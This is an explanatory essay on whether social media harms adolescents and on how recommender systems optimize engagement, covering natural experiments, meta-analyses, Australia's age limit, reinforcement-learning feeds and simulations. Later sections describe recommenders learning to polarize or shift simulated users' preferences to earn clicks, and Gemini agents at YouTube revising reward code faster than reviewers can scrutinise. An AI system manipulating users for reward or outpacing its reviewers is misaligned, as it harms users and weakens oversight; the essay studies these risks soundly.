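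Other critics argue that the correlation is too small to matter. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large datasets and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, worked with Kaye and other colleagues to combine 46 studies of young people in *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated*. They found a negligible link between hours of use and mental health problems, which did not differ between the sexes (summarised in Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*).

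Haidt and Rausch say that such averages combine outcomes that researchers should keep separate. One review of 226 studies found that social media use had a correlation of only 0.01 with a broad measure of well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

Even these correlations are small, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. But a small correlation is compatible with a large difference in risk between the heaviest and lightest users. For example, if heavy users spend 2.5 standard deviations more time on social media than light users, a correlation of 0.13 implies that their symptoms are about a third of a standard deviation worse. If 10% of light users are depressed, about 17% of heavy users would then be in the depressed range (the 2.5 and the 10% are both invented). So the two sides are partly describing the same association in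 different terms, and neither description shows what causes it.

The international pattern does not fit Haidt's account well. The same apps spread across most of the world, but young people's happiness has fallen unusually far in the English-speaking countries. South Korea, one of the world's most connected countries, was the only place in the PISA comparison where life satisfaction rose significantly. If social media is a major cause, its effect must depend heavily on local conditions.

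### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, expanded to other colleges in groups, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose Facebook reached College A in autumn 2004 and College B a year later. Between spring 2004 and spring 2005, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.12 SD at A and by 0.04 SD at B (invented numbers). The change at B estimates what would have happened at A without Facebook, so Facebook's estimated effect is 0.08 SD. This estimate is valid only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. Braghieri and colleagues checked that assumption in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college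 who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

Braghieri and colleagues estimated a harm of 0.085 SD, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This corresponds to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and similar characteristics made them most susceptible to mental illness. Those students also received more diagnoses of depression and took more antidepressants. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that reduced stigma explained the results.

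The most likely explanation is that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The harm was greater for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also began to believe that their peers drank more.

This is some of the best evidence for Haidt's view, because it measures what happens when a whole community joins a platform. Under strong assumptions, Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. Social media would then be a substantial cause, though other causes would account for most of the increase.

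The study gives less support to the idea that effects on groups are much larger than effects on individuals. Its estimate is only slightly larger than the 0.060 SD that adults gained by leaving Facebook individually in 2020. But the comparison is rough, because the students were past puberty, the survey covered at most two and a half years of use, and few students could have used Facebook on a phone.

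Researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet in a similar way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened after broadband arrived, especially among girls and young women. They found one exception, an American study in which broadband improved well-being, apparently because it helped local economies. All these studies measure internet access, so they cannot separate the effects of social media from those of other online activity.

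### A disputed meta-analysis

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Ferguson's meta-analysis of 27 experiments on social media use found that reducing it improved mental health by an average of 0.088 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* quotes his conclusion that the average effects "are no different from zero".

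That conclusion goes too far. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a benefit of 0.19 SD, the effect a later meta-analysis found for depression. Ferguson's result is therefore consistent both with no effect and with nearly everything Haidt says about depression in these experiments.

Haidt's side also objected to how Ferguson chose and combined the studies. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, part of a series on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, lists errors in effect sizes, sample sizes and the selection of studies. When researchers divided the experiments in Ferguson's meta-analysis by length, those under a week made people feel worse (−0.175 SD) and longer ones made them feel better (+0.156 SD). Haidt and Rausch attribute the early discomfort to something like withdrawal. This is plausible, but the researchers divided the experiments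 after the results were available, and with only 27 studies it is easy to find some division that produces a striking contrast.

In *Researchers agree on a solid consensus in the great "meta-analysis" quarrel*, Males draws the opposite conclusion from the reanalyses, arguing that everyone has found almost no effect. An improvement of 0.156 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

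The later meta-analysis covered 32 experiments with 5,544 participants. Reducing social media use improved depression by 0.19 SD, anxiety by 0.28 SD and well-being by 0.22 SD. These effects are more than three times as large as those in the 2020 trials of Facebook and Instagram, which had several times as many participants as all 32 experiments combined. Small trials often exaggerate effects, partly because striking results are easier to publish. Participants also know they have cut down and may expect to feel better. But most people in the 2020 trials moved much of their time to other apps, which could have hidden some of the benefit. An average benefit between the two sets of estimates seems reasonable for young adults, but few of these experiments involved teenagers.

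### What the US National Academies concluded

In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research. According to the National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health*, the literature "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Mark Zuckerberg cited the review in his defence before the Senate. But the committee did not conclude that social media is safe. The National Academies' *To minimize harms and maximize benefits of social media to adolescent health* describes the evidence as insufficient and social media as able to both harm and benefit adolescents.

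The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) also explains why better evidence is hard to get. If everyone smoked, smoking could not explain much about who develops lung cancer. Similarly, nearly all teenagers use social media, and those who don't still have friends who do. Comparing individuals could therefore reveal little harm even if the platforms had made everyone worse off. The analogy is imperfect because hours of use vary widely, and studies do compare heavy users with light ones.

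Haidt and Rausch think policymakers should not wait for certainty. They want readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, under which a claim needs only to be more likely true than not. They say that if they are wrong, children will have waited until 16 for an account they could safely have had earlier, but if they are right and nobody acts, millions will suffer. This argument assumes that waiting does children little harm, but the committee noted that some isolated teenagers rely on support they find online.

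### How a small average can hide serious harm

Social media can affect people even if its average effect is near zero, as the statistician Matthew Jané points out about Ferguson's results in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"*. Real harm in some studies and real benefit in others could cancel out, as could harm and benefit to different people within a study.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would be depressed without social media, and that symptoms follow a normal distribution. The table compares two invented patterns of harm.

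| Effect of social media on 1,000 teenagers | Average change in mental health (SD) | Number depressed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 feel 0.05 SD worse | −0.05 | 109 |
| 100 feel 1 SD worse, 500 feel 0.1 SD better and 400 feel no different | −0.05 | 121 |

Both patterns have the same tiny average effect, but the uneven one causes more than twice as many extra cases of depression. Among the 100 teenagers whom social media harms, the number with depression rises from 10 to 39. An experiment that compared only averages couldn't distinguish the two patterns. The uneven one would make scores vary more, but only by about 5%, too little for a small trial to detect.

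Some evidence suggests that social media harms a vulnerable minority. Facebook's arrival did the most damage to students who were already susceptible. In a trial of 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, those assigned to limit social media to one hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than the others. But if researchers divide a sample into enough groups, one may appear to be harmed, so they need to say in advance whom they expect to be vulnerable.

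The distinction also matters for policy. If the harm falls on a minority, a rule for every teenager would protect the 100 in the example but take a small benefit away from the 500, a conflict that doesn't arise if the harm is slight but universal. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute has argued that even an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

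### Trials with teenagers

Researchers have only recently begun to run such trials with schoolchildren. *Innovations in Practice* describes a pilot with 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18. For 21 days, 26 gave up smartphones and social media, 26 did the same but received a basic phone, and 30 carried on as usual. One or both of the groups that gave up smartphones showed tentative improvements in sleep, depressive symptoms, stress and working memory, but these had disappeared two months after the trial. The groups were so small that the pilot shows little more than that such a trial is feasible.

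The British government commissioned a larger but less rigorous study. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a qualitative report on 13- to 17-year-olds who tried one of three restrictions: a daily limit of 15 minutes per app, a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, or no social media apps. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, 309 households took part for a month. All three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, but many teenagers felt cut off from their friends. Participants knew what the study was about, and its design could not show whether the restrictions caused the improvements.

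A trial in Bradford, England, should provide much better evidence. In *The IRL Trial*, Lewer and Orben (2026) plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 schools. For six weeks, an app will limit some pupils to an hour of social media a day and block it overnight, while the other pupils' app will only record their use. The main outcome is anxiety.

The researchers will assign whole year groups instead of individual pupils, so most of a pupil's classmates will face the same limit. This should reduce the fear of missing out and capture some of the group effects that Haidt considers important. Pupils may still have friends in other years who are online as usual, and six weeks is a short part of adolescence. The trial is due to finish in May 2027.

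### Early results from Australia

Australia has the closest thing to a national experiment. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 conducted shortly before the rule began and about three months afterwards.

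| Survey answer | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child uses a restricted platform | about 86% | about 81% |
| Child uses social media daily | about 61% | about 58% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent is unaware of the child's use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. This is little evidence that social media is harmless, because most children were still using it. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The share of children who think everyone else is on social media fell, which may matter more in the long run because the collective trap depends partly on that belief.

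An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found even less change in behaviour. After three months, more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell only slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

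Future surveys will be informative only if enforcement improves enough to reduce children's use. Even then, researchers will have to separate the law's effects from anything else that happened to Australian teenagers at the time, because the rules changed for the whole country at once.

### Time on social media and the ranking of posts

Nearly all of this evidence is about access to social media or time spent on it, and very little is about how platforms order posts, as with the trials in which adults left a platform. Facebook reached the colleges before it had a feed. The trials with teenagers restrict whole apps, including messages from friends. Unwanted sexual advances depend mainly on whether strangers can contact children. Haidt could therefore be right that social media caused the decline even if engagement-based ranking was not the cause.

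As with adults, optimizing for engagement could still harm teenagers by keeping them on a platform longer, even if the posts are innocuous. Haidt and Rausch quote an internal Meta email, disclosed in a lawsuit, saying the company's "overall goal remains total teen time spent".

In one meta-analysis, the odds of depression rose by about 13% with each additional daily hour of social media. American teenagers spend nearly five hours a day on it. If ranking accounts for one of those hours (an invented figure) and the association is entirely causal, removing ranking would lower the odds of depression by about 12%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the association is likely to have other causes.

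Ranking could also make each hour on social media worse by changing what teenagers see. In an internal survey of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Software that learns from what people linger on might well show a girl more of these posts. But she might see just as many in a chronological feed if she follows models and fitness influencers, and the survey did not compare ranked and chronological feeds.

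Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly giving teenagers a ranked or a chronological version of the same app, then comparing how long they used it, what they saw and how they felt. The large trials comparing the two kinds of feed, on Facebook, Instagram and X, were designed to study politics among adults.

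## Whether feeds optimize the next click or long-term use

Experiments on users measure how a feed affects people, but they can't show whether the software was trained to produce those effects. In the most dramatic version of the slow-failure argument, a feed sacrifices clicks today to build a habit by next month. Whether a feed could do this depends on how far into the future its training objective counts user behavior.

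A myopic objective counts only the user's response to the item shown now. If a post makes someone more interested in similar posts next week, that doesn't raise the system's score, so training doesn't push the system towards changing people, though it may still change them by accident. A long-horizon objective also counts the user's later behaviour, such as further clicks in the same visit or returning next week, so changing the user can raise the score.

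Companies that want a longer horizon often use reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that earn the highest total reward over a sequence of steps. In a feed, the action is showing an item, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The usual total is a discounted sum:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current item, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the system is fully myopic, and close to 1 it weights later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

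Suppose a system can show item A or item B, and the visit ends after one more item (the numbers are invented). A has a 0.6 chance of a click and leaves the chance of a click on the next item at 0.4. B has only a 0.5 chance of a click but raises the chance for the next item to 0.8. If the next click is weighted by γ, the expected totals are 0.6 + 0.4γ for A and 0.5 + 0.8γ for B.

| γ | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
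|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.10 | B |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.22 | B |

The myopic system picks A, and any system with γ above 0.25 picks B. The calculation is the same whether B raises the next chance because it is the first lesson of a good guitar course or because it is a video that ends on a cliffhanger. So a long horizon is not a fault in itself, and it can even protect users. Clickbait does well under a myopic objective because the disappointment comes after the click, but a system that counted later behaviour could learn to avoid clickbait.

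Optimizing over a longer horizon makes a difference only if the current recommendation affects what happens next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the user's current state doesn't help predict the next one, reinforcement learning is no better than an ordinary predicted score.

### From predicted clicks to reinforcement learning

The ordinary ranking score is myopic. Ranking by watch time is just as myopic as ranking by clicks if the system counts only the time spent on the video it is about to show.

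Facebook was an early exception, although it started with notifications rather than the feed. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that Facebook used to filter notifications with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much like a feed's ranking score. This score missed effects that appeared long after the decision or that nobody could trace to a single notification. The new system earned a reward for activity on Facebook and incurred a penalty for each notification sent. It estimated the discounted total of future rewards and penalties for sending each notification and for dropping it, and sent the notification if the first total was sufficiently larger. In tests the system increased activity and "meaningful interactions", and Facebook adopted it for certain types of notifications.

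A second model decided when to notify people who manage Facebook pages. Its training data covered several weeks, so it could learn which managers would stay active if Facebook kept notifying them. Earlier models had increased managers' activity but lowered the share of notifications they clicked on. The new one increased daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering that share. This is fairly close to what critics fear, since the model was used to identify people it could keep active over the long term. But a system that counts later behaviour can also learn when not to notify people. This matters because Facebook's year-long test found that sending more notifications eventually lowered engagement.

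*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that uses reinforcement learning to help select candidate recommendations from millions of videos. It credits each recommended video with the clicks and watch time that follow, counting later ones less. The training data came from older recommenders that had made different choices, so the researchers gave more weight to choices the new system would make more often, counting an example double if the new system would recommend that video twice as often as the old ones did.

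To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues corrected only for the choice of the current video, not for differences in the choices before and after it. The system therefore learned which videos tended to lead to more viewing when older recommenders chose what came next. This is a long-horizon objective, but the system did not learn to plan a whole sequence of videos.

A recommender can also use reinforcement learning without optimizing for long-term use. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) report in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that the models platforms use to select candidates still typically learn from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next item a user will choose. They point out that OneRec, a well-known system that uses reinforcement learning, learns to agree with an existing ranking model's scores instead of maximizing long-term reward.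 Their own music recommender does add up likes and listening over a session, but they have tested it only on recorded data.

### How far ahead current systems look

The discount factor γ applies per step rather than per day, so a system's time horizon depends on both γ and how long each step lasts. With a γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and with a γ of 0.75 it counts for about 6%. Ten steps might be ten short videos watched in five minutes or ten visits to a favourite creator over several months.

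*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a recommender system from Pinterest, where people save images and videos to personal collections. Experimenting on real users could have worsened their feeds, so the researchers used an existing myopic model to simulate how users would respond to each video. The new system trained on these simulated users with a discount factor (γ) of 0.75, receiving a reward for each predicted save until the simulated user left.

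The reward doesn't include time spent, but keeping people from leaving still increases it, because they can't save anything once they have gone. As an invented example, suppose every ordinary video has a 10% chance of a save and never makes anyone leave. Showing one is worth 0.1 for the current video plus 0.3 for all later ones, or 0.4 in total. Another video has a 20% chance of a save, but half of the people who see it leave, so showing it is worth 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35. This system would show the ordinary video, while a myopic system would show the other one because it counts only the current video.

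Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, optimizes for interactions over a longer period. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each meeting between a user and a creator as one step, however long the gap before the next. The system adjusts a post's ordinary ranking score according to how much the user is likely to interact with its creator in future, by clicking, watching, following or sending paid gifts. In 53% of cases, Kuaishou's stored histories were too short to show the previous meeting, so the researchers trained another model to predict what the next meeting would look like. In simulations, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 worked best.

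*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify system for recommending new podcasts that people will still be playing 60 days later, without waiting 60 days to identify them. The system starts with a forecast based on older shows and updates it every day as listeners return or drop off. It also tracks how uncertain each forecast is, so that it keeps trying shows that might turn out well. It judges each recommendation by two months of listening to that show, but it doesn't estimate how today's podcast will affect a listener's response to next week's recommendations.

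Pinterest has also found simpler ways to look beyond the current visit. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) expanded the usual weighted sum to include the predicted chance that someone will save a post and return to it. A return counts if the person sees the post again in their collection on the same day, the most common case, or taps on it there within a week. The researchers consider reinforcement learning over several days too difficult at Pinterest's scale because a sequence may include thousands of recommended items.

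*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) looks for early signs that someone will become a regular Pinterest user. The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week, about 4% of whom went on to use it at least three days a week for two weeks. Saving posts and exploring related posts in depth predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not once the researchers allowed for how many posts people had seen. Pinterest now ranks posts partly by how likely they are to lead to saves, downloads and similar actions later in the session. The link to regular use is only a correlation, and people who were about to become regular users anyway may save more.

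| System | Later behaviour it counts | Horizon | Result of live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | Further saves | One session | Videos watched for at least 10 seconds +15.81%, saves +3.69% |
| Pinterest (Wang and colleagues) | Saves, downloads and similar actions | Usually one session | Weekly active users about +0.1% |
| Pinterest (Jiang and colleagues) | Returning to a saved post | Up to one week | Active users +0.1% |
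| Kuaishou (Li and colleagues) | Further interactions with the same creator | Potentially months | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Spotify (Zhang and colleagues) | Listening to the same podcast | 60 days | Better than a version that did not use early signals |

The effect within a session is far larger than any effect on whether people come back. Part of the reason may be that RecoMind was compared with a weak baseline, a myopic system that ranked videos only by the chance that a user would save them. Its advantage over an ordinary score that combines many kinds of engagement would probably be smaller. RecoMind's designers left optimization beyond a single session to future work.

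The effects on retention are tiny. An increase of 0.1% is one extra active user for every thousand. Li and colleagues say that Kuaishou's 0.021% increase reflects "millions of additional active users", but 0.021% of even a billion users is only 210,000. None of these changes turned large numbers of people into habitual users within the few weeks or months the tests lasted. Companies make many such changes, though, and twenty improvements of 0.1% would add up to about 2%.

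Revenue can respond much more strongly than retention. When Kuaishou used its system to increase revenue from live streams, where viewers send creators paid gifts, revenue rose by 38.64%. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%), but even the low end is hundreds of times the effect on weekly retention in the short-video test.

It is unclear which horizon is better for users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide deliberately whether to open the app, but not always when to leave. Return visits would then be a better guide to what users want than their activity during a visit. But the model leaves out habit, and someone may return every morning out of a habit they would rather not have.

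### How A/B tests lengthen the horizon

Even a feed with a fully myopic ranking model can come to favour long-term use, because the company decides which model to keep. Suppose it has two myopic versions whose weights differ slightly, so one shows item A from the earlier example and the other shows item B. In an A/B test that counts all clicks, people who see A click an average of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 times, and people who see B click 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 times. The company launches the second version because it leads to more clicks on the next item, even though neither version calculates anything about that item.

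Engineers might call the training of each version the inner loop and the choice between versions the outer loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how an outer loop can change what software learns. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, the program guessed zero for both, because the benefit of guessing higher came too late to count.

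The researchers then trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many programs now learned to make the guess that helped them later, although they were still scored on prediction accuracy and only the selection step was new. The same kind of selection also made users' interests drift faster in a toy simulation of news recommendation.

A company's A/B tests are a much weaker form of selection than the experiment's outer loop, which copied everything the best programs had learned, many times during a single training run. A platform compares a limited number of versions over several weeks, and its managers can reject one that wins for a reason they dislike. But platforms test on real people and may keep testing for years.

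As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried repeatedly moving the programs between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Even a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

The outer loop's time horizon depends on what the company measures and for how long. At Pinterest, for example, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues introduced a penalty for posts that people opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall results improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active and less likely to return. The researchers found that half a second was a better threshold for these users, and a later launch with separate thresholds for regular and less regular users helped both groups.

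In this case, a longer test helped the company and probably also the users who had been leaving. But a retention test can't distinguish people who return because they value the platform from people who return out of habit. So even if a feed optimizes only the next click, people who use such tests to adjust it can steer it toward long-term use, as critics worry, without intending to make it habit-forming.

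### YouTube's self-improving recommender

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube ranking model that uses reinforcement learning to maximize a reward based on what people do during a session. Google judges the results by separate "north star" metrics, which it can measure only in live tests lasting days or weeks. Engineers used to search for changes to the reward and the model that would improve these metrics. Agents built on Gemini, Google's language model, now do most of this work.

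The first agent proposes changes and tests them on recorded data. To find a better reward, it searches users' histories for patterns, such as whether people spend longer on videos that get shared, and writes new code based on what it finds. It evaluates each reward by checking whether the ranking model's predictions match some other sign of interest, such as long watches. Choosing the reward that the model predicts most accurately would favor crude ones such as clicks, which are easier to predict than rewards that also include satisfaction. A second agent chooses the most promising candidates, tests them on live users and stops the ones that do badly. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

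Several of the agents' changes have reached production. One multiplied the reward by a new factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the page where people watch videos by 0.17%. Another adjusted four settings of the reward and raised the same metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. The agents took two weeks to find settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. On average, the agents' changes did better on the YouTube-wide metric than 64% of recent launches by people.

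These gains are small, but the agents make the search much faster. They run roughly 100 experiments a week, while engineers run one to ten, and using the language model cost only about $20,000 over six months. More experiments also produce more false successes. If YouTube ran live tests of 100 changes that did nothing, two or three would look significantly better by chance at the usual 95% confidence level.

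YouTube's ranking model optimizes a proxy, and the agents revise that proxy by trial and error to raise other measurements that take longer to collect. This resembles the fourth step in *What failure looks like*, where fixing proxies itself becomes a process of trial and error.

People at YouTube still control the process. They choose the north star metrics, set limits on side effects and decide what to launch. The agents' proposals are usually about ten lines of code with a short explanation, so an engineer can read them. Engineers were already using trial and error to choose between rewards, through A/B tests, before the agents were introduced.

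The final review is a limited safeguard because the reviewers look at the experiment's metrics. If a new reward raised those metrics by making people more dependent on YouTube, the experiment would look like a success. To notice the problem, someone would have to read the code and work out why the reward raised the metrics, or measure something else, such as whether people were glad they had spent the time. The agents can already use survey responses when they design a reward, but Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the north star metrics only as business metrics. At 100 experiments a week, reviewers would also have much less time to investigate each result.

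## Whether feeds change users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy

A feed could also get more clicks by changing the people who use it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that this is already happening. He wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just show people what they like. In his account, people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the software learns to make people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

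A feed can get more clicks from a user whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose a moderate clicks on 30% of articles, whether left-wing or right-wing, while a partisan clicks on 60% of left-wing articles and no right-wing ones. If a feed showed them equal numbers of each at random, both would click on 30%. Once the feed has learned their tastes, it can raise the partisan's rate to 60% by showing only left-wing articles, but the moderate's rate stays at 30% whatever it shows.

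Russell claims that changing users would raise the software's score, that the software can learn through training how to change them, and that feeds have changed real people for this reason. Evidence that feeds change people isn't enough to establish the last claim, because newspapers and television also change their audiences' tastes without any software having learned that doing so raises its score.

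Whether a recommender has an incentive to change users' preferences depends on its training objective. Russell describes software that maximizes the chance of a click on the items it presents. That objective ignores later clicks, so the incentive would have to come from a longer horizon or from the company's A/B tests. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues reward recommendations that lead people to adopt uses beyond their established interests. So at least one company has deployed an objective that rewards changing what users do, although this change broadens their interests, while Russell fears that feeds narrow them.

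### Whether the gain is large enough to learn from

In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did, because changing people is hard. He thought any gain from making people more predictable might be much smaller than both the random variation in their behaviour and the gain from showing them what they already like.

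This objection depends on how far ahead the system optimizes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a political video is 0.5 percentage points less likely to get a click than the best alternative, but makes the user 0.01 points more likely to click on every later recommendation. If later clicks count in full, the system makes up the loss after 50 recommendations. With a discount factor of 0.9 per recommendation, all later recommendations together count as much as nine undiscounted ones, so the system gives up 0.5 points to gain 0.09. With a factor of 0.99, they count as much as 99, and it gains 0.99 points. The system therefore benefits from causing tiny changes in users only if it optimizes far ahead and the changes last.

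The objection about noise is stronger for individuals than for whole populations. If users click on 5% of recommendations, detecting an increase of 0.01 percentage points takes about 75 million recommendations in each of two groups. One person sees far fewer than that, even in years of heavy use, so software could not learn from that person's data alone how to cause such a small change in them. But a large platform could easily collect enough data to learn a method that works on people in general.

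Freitas-Groff also doubted that one video changes anyone much. If changing someone takes hundreds of videos, the clicks on those videos should matter far more in training than the videos' later effect on the person.

A participant in an online discussion, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, made the same point with a thought experiment. If watching extreme political content did not make people any more predictable, would training still produce a recommender that shows them so much of it? The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

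I find that guess plausible for most of the systems that companies have described, since they count little beyond the current session.

 

If it is right, Russell's explanation is wrong, but the effect he worries about could still occur. People who watch a lot of extreme videos might come to prefer them, even if that change played no part in why the software recommended them.

### Three simulations

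Researchers have tested the claim about capability on simulated users, whose preferences they can observe directly. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender that learned to predict which article a user would click on. They assumed that seeing an article on a topic always makes people more interested in that topic, and that people use the service more if the top article appeals to them and less if it doesn't.

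When the researchers repeatedly copied the most accurate recommenders and discarded the least accurate, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type. At a given level of accuracy, this selection increased the shifts only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, apparently because weaker ones couldn't exploit them.

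An audience can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind if moderate users leave. Suppose 500 moderates click on 2% of recommendations and 500 partisans click on 8%, for an average of 5%. If half the moderates leave, the average rises to 6%. A system scored on its click rate would seem to have improved, although total clicks would have fallen by a tenth. Companies that track their number of users have reason to notice this and stop it.

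Krueger and colleagues also found that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. In another test, a program could "cooperate", which lowered its reward by half a point in the current round but raised it by a full point in the next. A program that counts only the current round should never cooperate. But a program using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the current action instead of the earlier one.

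Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found. A Q-learning program, rewarded for clicks, learned a strategy with three stages:

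1. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it worked out which side the user was on.
2. During the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the other side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan.
3. For the rest, it mostly showed posts from the user's own side.

A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing this user only left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts provoked the user enough to raise the chance of clicking on a left-wing post to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, showing those ten first would get an average of 16. The program did not use this strategy on centrists, who could not be polarized in the simulation.

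A much simpler program earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training produced manipulation even though an alternative was about as good. But it also suggests that deliberate manipulation gained little even in a setting where it was possible, although the random choices would have polarized some users by accident. The researchers also chose a version of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, unlike the versions companies use for much larger problems.

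The third study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022), simulated users who started with similar tastes and gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve, as in Russell's argument.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a longer period. They judged the items users chose by three standards: users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that chose items at random. Finally, they trained a third recommender that also had to do well by the last two standards. The table gives the average total per user.

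| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up with items that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, so a feed can change preferences even without an incentive to do so.

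The penalized system's engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalized long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe it as only slightly lower, but 30% is a very large loss for companies that count a 0.1% gain as a success.

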